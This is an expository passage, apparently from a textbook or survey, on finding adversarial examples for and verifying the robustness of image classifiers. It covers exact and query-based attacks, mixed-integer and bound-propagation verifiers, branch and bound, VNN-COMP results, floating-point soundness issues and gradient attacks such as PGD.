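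Some classifiers have fast exact attacks. For most of these classifiers, the set of misclassified inputs splits into a few convex pieces, so an attacker can quickly find the nearest point in each piece and keep the closest.

| Classifier | Convex pieces | Number of pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, k classes | half-spaces | k − 1 |
| One decision tree | boxes | at most one per leaf |
| Nearest neighbour | cells around training points | at most one per training point |
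| K trees with n leaves each | overlaps of boxes | up to n<sup>K</sup> |
| Network with n ReLUs | parts of linear regions | up to 2<sup>n</sup> for each wrong class |

A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the first input is at most 0.5, until it reaches a leaf with a label. The inputs that reach a given leaf form a box. Suppose a tree assigns the label B only if the first input is above 0.5 and the second is above 0.3. The sample (0.4, 0.6) gets the label A, and the nearest B is just over 0.1 away, because only the first input has to change. In *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (2019), Chen, Zhang and colleagues used these boxes to find the minimum adversarial distance in time proportional to the size of the tree.

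The problem becomes NP-complete when many trees vote. A reduction from 3SAT shows this, because a tree with three questions can check one clause and the vote can count the true clauses. Each region of an ensemble combines one leaf from each tree. With 200 trees of eight leaves each, there are about 10<sup>180</sup> combinations, but most are impossible because the leaves' boxes don't overlap. Chen and colleagues proved that an exact search takes polynomial time if the number of trees or the number of inputs is fixed.

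A designer can also build an ensemble that is easy to verify. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) proposes "large-spread" ensembles, in which different trees' thresholds for the same feature are so far apart that no allowed change to that feature can affect two trees. The attacker can then treat each tree separately. For m trees with N nodes in total, verification takes time proportional to N + m log m.

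A nearest-neighbour classifier gives an input the label of the closest training example. To cause an error, the attacker has to move the input closer to some example of another class than to every example of the correct class. Once that example is chosen, each comparison with an example of the correct class is a linear constraint on the change, so finding the smallest change in L2 distance is a convex problem. *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (2019) solves one such problem for each training example of another class and keeps the smallest change. This takes polynomial time but still a lot of computation, since CIFAR-10 has 45,000 training images outside any given class.

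Degree-2 polynomial threshold functions are a partial exception. These classifiers use the sign of a polynomial that can contain squares and products of two inputs. According to Marro and Lombardi, a polynomial-time algorithm for them either finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists. *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan, 2019) gives a weaker guarantee. Under L-infinity, its algorithm either finds an adversarial example within γ × epsilon or proves that none exists within epsilon.

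Maximising a quadratic function over a box is NP-hard, so Awasthi and colleagues solve an easier convex problem and accept a point that may lie outside the box, at a distance of up to γ times epsilon. For linear classifiers γ is 1, so the answer is exact. For classifiers of degree 2, γ grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of inputs. If γ were 3 and epsilon 0.01, the algorithm might return an adversarial example at a distance of 0.03 without settling whether there is one within 0.01.

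### Attackers who can only ask for labels

An attacker without the model's weights is also limited by the number of queries they can make. In 2005, Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek asked whether such an attacker can find a change close to the smallest one that evades the model, using a number of queries polynomial in the number of input features. Researchers now call this problem near-optimal evasion.

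Finding the worst point is easy against a linear classifier. An attacker can change one input at a time, in both directions, and use binary search to find where the label flips. In the earlier example, with weights (2, −1, 0.5), a score of 0.3 and no limits on valid inputs, the label flips when the first input falls by 0.15, the second rises by 0.3 or the third falls by 0.6. The smallest of these, 0.15, is the minimum L1 distance. Because doubling a weight halves the flip distance, the attacker can also work out the relative sizes of the weights, and from them the best change under L2 or L-infinity. With ten queries per direction, the search takes 60 queries for three inputs and 61,440 for a CIFAR-10 image.

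In 2012 Blaine Nelson and colleagues extended the theory to convex-inducing classifiers, which split the input space into two regions, at least one of them convex. Suppose the region with the sample's label is convex. The attacker moves one feature at a time up and down by a distance r, which takes 2d queries for d features. If any label changes, there is an adversarial example at distance r. If none changes, convexity guarantees that every weighted average of these 2d points also keeps the label. Those averages fill the whole L1 neighbourhood of radius r, so it contains no adversarial example. Binary search over r then finds the minimum distance to any precision.

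This test no longer works when the other region is the convex one, but Nelson and colleagues gave a random-walk method that still needs only polynomially many queries for L1. The attacker does not have to reconstruct the whole decision boundary in either case.

The test is much weaker for other distances. The same 2d points cover an L2 neighbourhood of radius only r/√d and an L-infinity neighbourhood of radius r/d, or r/28 and r/784 for MNIST. A ReLU network's decision regions needn't be convex, so unchanged labels at the 2d points don't guarantee unchanged labels between them.

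Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, studied the minimum number of queries an attacker needs to succeed. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the data distribution, the true labels and the learning algorithm, but not the training set. After making its queries, the attacker must commit to a change for every possible input. The attack succeeds if, with 99% probability over the choice of training set, it causes at least half the error that an attacker with full knowledge could cause.

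The lower bound on the number of queries comes from counting the attacker's possible plans. With q yes-or-no queries, the attacker can receive at most 2<sup>q</sup> different sets of answers, and so can choose among at most 2<sup>q</sup> plans of attack. If each plan works against only one in a million of the classifiers that training might produce, the attacker needs about a million plans, which takes at least 20 queries. A learning algorithm is therefore harder to attack if its decision boundary depends heavily on the particular training examples.

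Głuch and Urbanke studied nearest-neighbour classifiers on a task in which the two classes lie on parallel line segments and the attacker can move a point by a tenth of the gap between them. The boundary at each place depends only on nearby training examples, so learning about one stretch reveals little about the rest. They proved that, to achieve a certain fixed share of the largest possible error, an attacker needs a number of queries proportional to the number of training examples. An attacker who has the training set needs no queries and can compute the optimal attack in polynomial time.

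For networks with quadratic units that separate two concentric spheres, their lower bound on the number of queries is proportional to the input dimension. For an image the size of those in CIFAR-10, that would be thousands of queries, which an attacker can often make. They suggest that linear classifiers and ordinary neural networks may be much easier to attack with few queries than nearest-neighbour classifiers.

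## Exact search that rules out whole regions at once

A complete verifier is a program that, given enough time, either finds an adversarial example in a neighbourhood or proves that there is none. It needs the network's weights to compute a lower bound on the margin over a whole region. If the bound is positive, it discards the region, so it tests hardly any of the points individually.

### One linear program for each pattern

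The exact algorithm that follows from Sälzer and Lange's proof solves one linear program for each on-off pattern of the ReLUs. A linear program minimises a weighted sum subject to linear inequalities. Here the sum is the margin, and the inequalities keep the input inside the L-infinity neighbourhood and make the sign of each ReLU's input match the pattern. Standard software quickly solves linear programs with thousands of variables.

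The search is hard because there are so many patterns. A small image classifier with 4,804 ReLUs has up to 2<sup>4804</sup> of them, or about 10<sup>1446</sup>. Verifiers can still handle such a network because most of its ReLUs never switch within a small neighbourhood, and one bound can often rule out a huge number of the remaining patterns.

### Writing a ReLU as a yes-or-no choice

A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, encode the whole network as one such program. Suppose a ReLU has input x and output y, and x stays between l and u throughout the neighbourhood, where l is negative and u is positive. The encoding adds a variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

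- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ x
- y ≤ u × a
- y ≤ x − l × (1 − a)

If a is 0, the first and third inequalities force y to be 0, and the second then requires x to be zero or negative. If a is 1, the second and fourth force y to equal x, and the first then requires x to be zero or positive. The four inequalities therefore describe the ReLU exactly, and a indicates whether the ReLU is on.

To check a sample, the program adds the condition that some wrong class scores higher than the correct one. Any solution is an adversarial example, and if there is no solution, the neighbourhood contains none. The same encoding gives the minimum adversarial distance if the solver minimises the distance to the sample instead.

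Solvers start by letting a take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem an ordinary linear program. This standard relaxation of a ReLU allows the pair (x, y) to lie anywhere in the triangle between the ReLU's graph and the straight line joining the graph's two ends. The triangle contains every true pair, so a lower bound on the relaxed margin is also a lower bound on the real one. But it also contains false pairs. With l = −1 and u = 1, for example, the relaxation allows an output of 0.5 for an input of 0, where the real output is 0.

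At x = 0, this error can be as large as −l × u / (u − l), which is 0.5 for a range of −1 to 1, 5 for a range of −10 to 10, and 0.09 for a range of −0.1 to 1.

### Tight bounds and unstable ReLUs

If l is zero or more, the ReLU is always on, and if u is zero or less, it is always off. Neither case needs the variable a, so only unstable ReLUs add yes-or-no choices.

The simplest way to find l and u is interval arithmetic, which computes the range of each quantity from the ranges of the quantities before it. Suppose a ReLU receives 2x₁ − x₂, the sample is (0.4, 0.3) and epsilon is 0.1. Then x₁ runs from 0.3 to 0.5 and x₂ from 0.2 to 0.4, so the input runs from 0.2 to 0.8 and the ReLU is always on. With an epsilon of 0.3, x₁ runs from 0.1 to 0.7 and x₂ from 0 to 0.6, so the input runs from −0.4 to 1.4 and the ReLU is unstable.

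Interval arithmetic gets looser with each layer, so it can classify a ReLU as unstable when it never actually switches. A linear program gives tighter ranges but takes longer. Tjeng and colleagues compute the interval first and solve a linear program only if the ReLU still looks unstable. They tested this and other choices on an MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, at an L-infinity epsilon of 0.1:

| Method | Mean time per image |
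|---|---|
| Full method | 3.5 s |
| Linear programs for every ReLU | 7.8 s |
| Bounds computed for all valid images, not just the neighbourhood | 58 s |
| Both bounds replaced by the larger one, as −M and M | 4,598 s |

The third row leaves out about an hour of one-time preparation for the verifier. In the last row, a ReLU whose input runs from 2 to 3 gets the range −3 to 3, so the solver has to treat it as unstable even though it is always on.

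Using the full method, Tjeng and colleagues compared networks that had been trained in different ways to resist attacks:

| MNIST network | ReLUs | Unstable, on average | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, trained on bounds | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| Same design, trained on PGD attacks | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
| Larger convolutional, trained on bounds | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |
| One hidden layer, trained on bounds | 500 | 298 | 312 s |

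The total number of ReLUs predicts verification time poorly. The smallest network took the longest, and the largest was faster than one a tenth of its size. The number of unstable ReLUs is a better predictor, though it isn't the only factor. On the small convolutional network trained on bounds, the verifier ruled out an average of 6.6 of the nine wrong labels from the bounds alone, compared with 3.1 for the same design trained on attacks and none for the network with one hidden layer.

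With 121 unstable ReLUs, about 10<sup>36</sup> patterns are still possible, but the solver examined an average of only 1.9 subproblems per image on this network. For most images it needed none, because the bounds alone were enough. The verifier finished all 10,000 test images in about ten hours on eight processor cores and found a worst-case error of exactly 4.38%. On a network of the same design trained on PGD attacks, the verifier reached its 20-minute limit on some images, so the worst-case error is only known to lie between 4.21% and 7.21%.

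Adding unstable ReLUs makes a network harder to verify, even when the function it computes stays the same. Ladner and colleagues' report on the 2026 verification competition describes a benchmark, ReluSplitter, that rewrites a network to make some stable ReLUs unstable without changing its outputs.

### Bound propagation on a small example

A network with a single input d, running from −1 to 1, shows how these bounds work and where they fail. Let its margin be

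0.4 + ReLU(2d) − 2 × ReLU(d)

ReLU(2d) always equals 2 × ReLU(d), so the margin is 0.4 everywhere and there are no errors.

Interval arithmetic gives ReLU(2d) a range of 0 to 2 and ReLU(d) a range of 0 to 1, so its lower bound on the margin is 0.4 + 0 − 2 × 1 = −1.6. This bound combines an output of 0 from ReLU(2d), which requires d ≤ 0, with an output of 1 from ReLU(d), which requires d = 1, because interval arithmetic doesn't track that both depend on the same input.

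The triangle relaxation keeps track of d. ReLU(2d) enters the margin with a plus sign, so a lower bound on the margin needs a lower bound on ReLU(2d), which is the larger of 0 and 2d. ReLU(d) enters with a minus sign and needs an upper bound. The line joining the ends of its graph gives (d + 1)/2. The margin is therefore at least 0.4 + max(0, 2d) − (d + 1):

| d | Relaxed margin | True margin |
|---|---|---|
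| −1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| −0.5 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| 0 | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The lower bound is now −0.6, which is better than −1.6 but still negative, so it doesn't rule out an error.

For a large network, even one linear program over all these triangles can take too long. Linear bound propagation is faster because it uses only one line below each ReLU and one above it. It works back from the output to the input, replacing each ReLU with whichever line gives a valid bound, until it has a single linear function of the input that is never above the margin. A simple formula gives the lowest value of that function over a box, as for a linear classifier. Graphics processors can do this for many regions at once.

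A verifier that stops here is incomplete. It can prove that some neighbourhoods are safe, but when the bound is negative, it cannot tell whether the neighbourhood contains an adversarial example. On small MNIST networks, Tjeng and colleagues compared the best lower bounds from such methods on the minimum adversarial distance with the exact values. Under L-infinity, the bounds were less than half the true distances.

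### Branch and bound

Branch and bound makes an incomplete method complete by applying it to smaller and smaller regions. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the region. If it is positive, discard the region.
2. If it is negative, take the input at which the bound is lowest and run the real network on it. If the network misclassifies it, stop, because this is an adversarial example.
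3. If the network is right, the negative bound was a false alarm. Choose an unstable ReLU and split the region in two, one part where the ReLU is on and one where it is off.
4. Go back to step 1 for each part. If no parts are left, the neighbourhood contains no errors.

In the example, the bound of −0.6 occurs at d = 0, where the real margin is 0.4. The negative bound is therefore a false alarm, and the program splits on ReLU(d), which switches at d = 0. When d is zero or more, both ReLUs are on and the margin is 0.4 + 2d − 2d = 0.4. When d is zero or less, both are off and it is again 0.4. Both bounds are positive, so one split completes the proof.

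Each split fixes one more ReLU. In the worst case, the program continues until every ReLU is fixed and solves one linear program for each pattern, so the running time can still grow exponentially with the number of unstable ReLUs. In practice, it can usually discard a region much earlier. If it proves a region safe after fixing 10 of 121 unstable ReLUs, it has ruled out up to 2<sup>111</sup> patterns with one bound.

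The same procedure can find the point with the lowest margin, as an optimal attack requires. The program keeps the lowest margin it has found so far and discards any region whose lower bound is at least that high. In the example, evaluating the network at d = 0 gives a margin of 0.4. Both halves have a lower bound of 0.4, so no point can have a lower margin, and d = 0 is optimal, as is every other point in this example.

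The order in which the program examines the regions matters when there is an error to find. Fukuda and colleagues give an example in which the bound is −2.7 for the whole neighbourhood, and −2.52 and −2.65 for its two parts. A program that works through the parts in the order it created them examines both before splitting either one further. Their method, ABONN, prioritizes regions with a very negative bound and regions already split many times, because an error is more likely there. It moves directly to the part with −2.65 and finds an adversarial example with two fewer bound computations. On 552 problems from MNIST and CIFAR-10, it was up to 24.7 times as fast as the verifiers they compared it with. The advantage should be largest where errors exist, since a proof of safety has to cover every region whatever the order.

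A verifier can also save work across samples. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, group images for which the network has similar on-off patterns and verify their neighbourhoods together. Their verifier treats each neighbourhood separately in the early layers and combines them in a later layer, where images of the same class have become more alike. Combining them at the input would create far too large a region, because even the closest two MNIST test images are 0.33 apart in L-infinity distance. If the joint proof fails, the verifier removes the image that seems to be the cause and continues with the others. The method made complete verification 2.3 times as fast on average.

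### What alpha-beta-CROWN adds

The best-known complete verifier is alpha-beta-CROWN, which combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound on a graphics processor. Most of its additions make the bounds tighter, so it needs fewer splits.

The "alpha" in alpha-beta-CROWN refers to the slopes of the lines that bound the ReLUs from below. For an unstable ReLU with input x, the line α × x is a valid lower bound for any α between 0 and 1. In the small example, this makes the margin at least −0.6 + (2α − 1) × d. If α is 0 or 1, the lowest value over the neighbourhood is −1.6, no better than interval arithmetic. If α is ½, d cancels out and the bound is −0.6, as good as the full triangle. In a real network, every unstable ReLU has its own slope, and alpha-beta-CROWN adjusts them all by gradient ascent to raise the bound. Every choice of slopes gives a valid bound, so the result holds even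 if the ascent stops at a local maximum, whereas a gradient search for an attack can miss one by stopping there.

The "beta" refers to weights that include the splits in the bound calculation. Suppose the program has split at d = 0 and is computing a lower bound on d for the region where d ≥ 0. Bound propagation over the original range from −1 to 1 gives −1. In this region, subtracting β × d for any positive β cannot raise the value, so a lower bound on d − β × d is also a lower bound on d. With β = 1, the expression is zero everywhere and the bound rises from −1 to 0. The program optimises these weights together with the slopes and avoids solving a linear program for every region.

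Cutting planes are extra inequalities that every real input satisfies but some of the relaxation's false points violate. In the example, ReLU(2d) ≥ 2 × ReLU(d) always holds. Adding this inequality removes the false point at d = 0, where the relaxation allowed ReLU(2d) = 0 and ReLU(d) = 0.5. This raises the bound from −0.6 to 0.4 without a split. The program can also derive cuts during the search. If it proves that no error occurs with one ReLU on and another off, it can exclude that combination in every other region.

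For smaller networks, alpha-beta-CROWN can pass the problem to a mixed-integer solver, using its own tight bounds for l and u. In 2025 its developers added Clip-and-Verify, which cuts away parts of a region that the bounds have already proved safe and then tightens the ranges in the earlier layers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that Clip-and-Verify more than halved the problem size and running time when verifying the stability of some neural controllers.

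Tighter bounds take longer to compute and aren't always worth the extra time. In *Veriphi*, a small project that came out of a hackathon, Deshmukh, Savin and Arya (2026) proved 62% of MNIST samples safe with plain bound propagation and 65% with optimised slopes, which took 1.2 times as long. They did not use the full branch and bound search, where a tighter bound can also make further splits unnecessary.

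### Running a cheap attack first

Verifiers usually run a heuristic attack before they try to prove robustness. If the attack finds an adversarial example, no proof is possible and the verifier can stop. Without the attack, the verifier might split the neighbourhood many times before reaching a region small enough to expose the error.

Deshmukh and colleagues measured how much time is saved by running simple gradient attacks before computing optimised bounds, using 512 MNIST samples at an epsilon of 0.1. Computing bounds for every sample took an average of 1.21 seconds per sample. Running the attacks first reduced this to 0.22 seconds, and the attacks found errors on 40% of the samples. If every sample took equally long to bound, skipping 40% of them would have reduced the average only to about 0.8 seconds. Either the attackable samples were also the slowest to bound, or something else differed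 between the two runs.

SuperSimple, an entrant in the 2026 competition, works without branch and bound. It runs PGD, then plain bound propagation, then bound propagation with optimised slopes, and stops if none of them settles the question. Ladner and colleagues report that it found violations in 1,007 instances, compared with 1,182 for alpha-beta-CROWN, but completed 544 proofs, compared with 1,982. On most of these benchmarks, then, branch and bound contributes far more to proofs than to finding violations.

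### What verifiers could solve in 2026

The 2026 VNN-COMP competition compared 13 verifiers on machines of equal cost, most with a single graphics processor. Its main track had 3,373 instances, each with its own network, property and time limit. Alpha-beta-CROWN won, as it had in 2025, and solved 3,164 instances (94%).

Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its two developers built it in about two months by directing an AI coding tool, Claude Code.

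The main track included aircraft controllers and malware detectors as well as image classifiers, and many of its networks were small. The image benchmarks give a better idea of what is possible for the neighbourhoods this subject is mostly about:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Input values | Time limit | Solved by alpha-beta-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, residual networks | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 160 of 200 (80.0%) |
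| TinyImageNet, residual network | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 177 of 200 (88.5%) |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 of 200 (61.5%) |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min on average | 18 of 18 (100%) |

CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet are datasets of small colour images with 100 and 200 classes respectively. Vibecheck did slightly better than alpha-beta-CROWN on TinyImageNet, solving 178 instances.

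The number of parameters doesn't predict difficulty any better than the number of ReLUs does. VGG-16 has about 1,900 times as many parameters as the transformers, yet alpha-beta-CROWN solved all the VGG-16 instances. These range from instances where only one pixel can change to ones where all 150,528 input values can. Changing one pixel leaves most of the network's ReLUs stable, so the result doesn't mean that verifiers can handle a network of this size at the usual values of epsilon.

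Transformers are harder because they are not piecewise linear. Their attention layers multiply computed values together and apply the softmax function, so fixing every ReLU doesn't make the network linear. Alpha-beta-CROWN handles this by also splitting the input ranges of other non-linear functions. The transformers in the benchmark had only two or three layers and an accuracy of about 60%, and the benchmark used an epsilon of 1/255, an eighth of the standard value.

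These percentages come from filtered sets of test images. The organisers of the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks removed images that plain bound propagation could verify. For the transformers, they also removed nearly all images on which PGD with 1,000 restarts had found an adversarial example, which makes a false proof hard to catch. The verifier ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, although it solved only 24.5% of the CIFAR-100 ones. Ladner and colleagues warn that the transformer benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers, so ACT's result isn't evidence that the problem is solved.

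A better picture of a complete test set comes from the preparation of another benchmark. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, trained six convolutional networks to be easy to verify and ran alpha-beta-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 reached the limit. Those runs alone used about 35 days of computing time. The results for the four CIFAR-10 networks, under L-infinity, were:

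| Epsilon | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Proved robust | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | normal width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8/255 | normal width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

For the normal-width network at the standard epsilon of 8/255, robust accuracy therefore lies between 35.5% and 36.8%. This is close to an exact answer for the full CIFAR-10 test set, but the network's ordinary accuracy is only 57%. For the wide network at 2/255, robust accuracy lies between 60.3% and 74.6%.

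The competition also included the kind of network that appears in the hardness proofs. Edoardo Manino built 100 ReLU networks from random 3SAT formulas with between 2 and 100 variables. Half of the formulas had a solution. Four verifiers, including alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck, solved all 100 with about 100 seconds for each. This is compatible with NP-hardness, which concerns how the worst case grows and doesn't determine how hard particular formulas of this size are. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) makes the same point about mixed-integer programs in general. Solving them is still NP-hard, but better algorithms and hardware have made solvers between a thousand and a million times as fast as in the early 2000s.

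### Proofs about real numbers and programs that round

The methods described so far treat a network as a function of real numbers, but the program that runs it uses floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and rounds the result of almost every operation. In single precision, the usual format for neural networks, 2<sup>24</sup> + 1 − 2<sup>24</sup> gives 0, because 2<sup>24</sup> + 1 has one binary digit too many and rounds back to 2<sup>24</sup>. The answer is 1 in double precision, or in single precision if the computer does the subtraction first. The same network can therefore produce different scores on different hardware, or even from one run to the next if parallel processors add the numbers in a different order.

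In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) hid faults from verifiers by building networks that contain a calculation whose result depends on the precision or the order of operations. They used that result as a switch. In real arithmetic the switch stays off and the network behaves normally, so a verifier can correctly prove it robust. On the targeted hardware the switch turns on and changes the network's labels. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. Doing the proof in exact arithmetic doesn't help, because the proof is still about a different function from the one that runs.

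Rounding seems to matter much less for networks that nobody has tampered with. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a certifier whose code has been formally proved correct. The certifier uses a Lipschitz constant to bound how far the margin can fall, and it calculates in exact fractions. On three ordinary networks, Murray found pairs of inputs that contradicted its certificates, but only for L2 neighbourhoods with an epsilon between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the usual values of epsilon, a search with PGD found no false certificate for any test image.

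Murray then changed the MNIST network's weights as an attacker might. He added a million to the value of every unit in the last hidden layer and subtracted the effect in the output layer. In real arithmetic the two changes cancel almost completely. But single-precision numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so adding a million to 0.4 and then subtracting it gives 0.375. The altered network was still right on 98.33% of test images, compared with 98.40% before, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 at an epsilon of 0.3. For 24 of these, the search found an image within the neighbourhood that the network, when run, labelled differently. On CIFAR-10 the same change produced 370 false certificates, or 7.9% of the total. These are minimum figures, because the search could have missed others.

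Complete verifiers are probably more vulnerable to rounding errors than the certifier Murray tested. That certifier's bounds are loose, so most images it certifies have some margin to spare. A complete verifier certifies every robust neighbourhood, even when the lowest margin is so close to zero that a tiny error can change the label.

One remedy, from Murray, is to bound how far rounding can move the scores from their exact values anywhere in the neighbourhood, and to require the margin to exceed that bound too. The method rejected every certificate that his searches had refuted. It certified almost as many images as before on most networks, though the drop was larger on CIFAR-10. It works only for fully connected networks with simple activation functions such as ReLU, and it is not a complete verifier.

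The alternative is to verify the program code itself. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give an example of what this can catch. In exact arithmetic, the SoftSign function, x / (|x| + 1), always rises with x, but in single precision its value drops slightly when x goes from 15 to about 15.000003. They ran eight general software verifiers on 912 small programs, from single functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers were right on 11% of the programs, wrong on 3%, and gave no answer for the rest. They conclude that these tools aren't ready for neural networks.

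### Checking counterexamples in the 2026 competition

To allow for rounding, earlier competitions applied a small tolerance to every condition that a claimed adversarial example had to meet, including the limits on the input, which enlarged the neighbourhood. If epsilon was 0.1, one verifier could submit an adversarial example at a distance of 0.10005 while another correctly proved that there was none within 0.1, and the old rules could count both answers as right.

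The 2026 rules require the input to lie inside the original neighbourhood, with no tolerance. The organisers then run the network on that input, using a fixed version of the software and an ordinary processor. The remaining tolerance of 0.0001 applies only to the output, so that a verifier doesn't lose points because its own software rounded differently.

Using the same software each time makes the check repeatable, but the reference run also rounds, so its result can still differ from that of real arithmetic very close to the boundary. Ladner and colleagues describe the new rule as a compromise.

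The organisers still have no comparable check for proofs, so they have to trust them unless another entrant finds an error. Even alpha-beta-CROWN gave one answer in 2026 that they scored as incorrect, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden errors. In the long term, they aim to require each verifier to write out its proof in a form that a separate program can check.

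## Approximate search with gradients or queries

An attacker who doesn't need a proof can ignore almost all of the neighbourhood. Most attacks run the network on one to several thousand points per sample and differ mainly in how they choose the points. This takes little enough computation to work on networks far too large for a complete verifier, but a failed attack rules out only the points it visited.

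### One step along the gradient's sign

The simplest attack visits a single point. Goodfellow and colleagues derived it by replacing the loss with a linear approximation. If g is the gradient of the loss at the sample x, then for a small change d:

L(x + d) ≈ L(x) + g·d

The right-hand side is linear in d, so the closed form for linear classifiers gives its exact maximum. Under an L-infinity limit, the attacker moves every input by epsilon in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. With a gradient of (0.5, −2, 0.1) and an epsilon of 0.1, the change is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), and the approximate loss rises by 0.05 + 0.2 + 0.01 = 0.26.

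This attack, the fast gradient sign method, is optimal for the linear approximation. Its success on the real network depends on how close to linear the loss is across the neighbourhood. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that many networks are linear enough. On MNIST, with an epsilon of 0.25, the attack raised the error rate of a maxout network, which is piecewise linear like a ReLU network, to 89.4%. On CIFAR-10, with an epsilon of 0.1, it raised that of a convolutional maxout network to 87.15%. Neither network had been trained to resist attacks. Carlini and Wagner stress that the attack was designed to be fast, not optimal.

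### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one, so it can follow the loss where it bends. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. Under L-infinity it works as follows:

1. Start at a random point in the neighbourhood.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
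3. Move every input by a fixed step in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Return any input that has left its permitted range to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

Suppose a pixel starts at 0.4 and epsilon is 0.3 under the L-infinity norm, so the pixel's permitted range is 0.1 to 0.7. If a step of 0.01 takes it from 0.695 to 0.705, the projection sets it to 0.7. Under L2, the projection instead shrinks the change across all pixels until its length is epsilon.

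Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network on PGD attacks and then attacked it with increasing effort, at an epsilon of 0.3:

| Attack | Points visited | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.8% |
| Sign attack | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps from one start | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps from one start | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps from each of 20 starts | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps from each of 20 starts | 2,000 | 89.3% |

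Each neighbourhood contains more than 10<sup>1,400</sup> images, so even the last attack evaluates almost none of them. This comparison slightly understates PGD's search, because each gradient gives the slope in all 784 directions, though only for the linear piece that contains the current point.

### A small network that defeats PGD

Take a network with one input d, which runs from −1 to 1, and this margin:

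1 + 0.5d − 4 × ReLU(d − 0.5)

| d | Margin | Where PGD goes next |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | stays |
| 0 | 1 | left |
| 0.75 | 0.375 | right |
| 1 | −0.5 | stays |

The sample is at d = 0. There the margin falls as d decreases, so PGD moves left until it reaches −1, where the margin is 0.5 and the label is still correct. The gradient still points left at −1, but the projection prevents any further move, so more steps don't help. The worst point is at the other end, d = 1, where the margin is −0.5. Branch and bound would find it with a single split at 0.5.

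PGD reaches the error only if it starts above 0.5, which a random start does with probability 1/4. With ten random starts, at least one would succeed 94% of the time.

Restarts help much less when many inputs all have to start in the right place. Suppose a network has ten such inputs and its margin is 14.5 plus the sum of 0.5dᵢ − 4 × ReLU(dᵢ − 0.5) over all ten. PGD moves each input separately, to 1 if it started above 0.5 and to −1 if it started below. The margin is −0.5 if all ten end at 1, but 0.5 if even one ends at −1. A random start therefore succeeds with probability (1/4)<sup>10</sup>, which is less than one in a million.

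### The claim that gradient attacks are enough

Mądry and colleagues argued that PGD does much better in practice than such examples suggest. They started it from 100,000 random points around each of five MNIST and CIFAR-10 images and ran it until the loss stopped rising. The runs ended at many different local maxima, about as far apart as random points in the neighbourhood, but their losses were similar, with no outliers. This held for both ordinary networks and networks trained on PGD attacks.

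They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher losses than PGD does. If so, a network that resists PGD would resist every such attack, so they called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) still summarises their finding as a sign that PGD reliably approximates the worst case among gradient-based attacks.

The experiment is good evidence about where PGD usually ends up, but much weaker evidence about the highest loss in the neighbourhood. If 100,000 random starts find no higher maximum, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 100,000 starts lead to one, but this does not limit how high that maximum could be. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated maxima with much higher loss could exist.

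In the ten-input network, most PGD runs end at similar values even though the worst point is far away. The final margin of a run is 9.5 minus the number of inputs that started above 0.5. The ten random starting positions largely average out, so about 87% of runs end with a margin between 5.5 and 8.5. After 100,000 restarts, the lowest margin found would most likely be 0.5, and PGD would have only about a 9% chance of having found the error.

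Inputs with similar losses can also lie on opposite sides of the decision boundary. On the MNIST network, increasing the number of starts from one to 20 lowered accuracy by 2.8 percentage points with 40 steps and by 2.5 percentage points with 100. The local maxima may have had nearly the same loss, but on some images the network misclassified only a few of them.

### Choosing a better loss

PGD usually maximises cross-entropy, so even a perfect search can miss errors. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) show this in *SDM* with a ten-class network at an epsilon of 8/255. The network classified one altered image correctly at a loss of 1.196 but misclassified another at a loss of 1.057.

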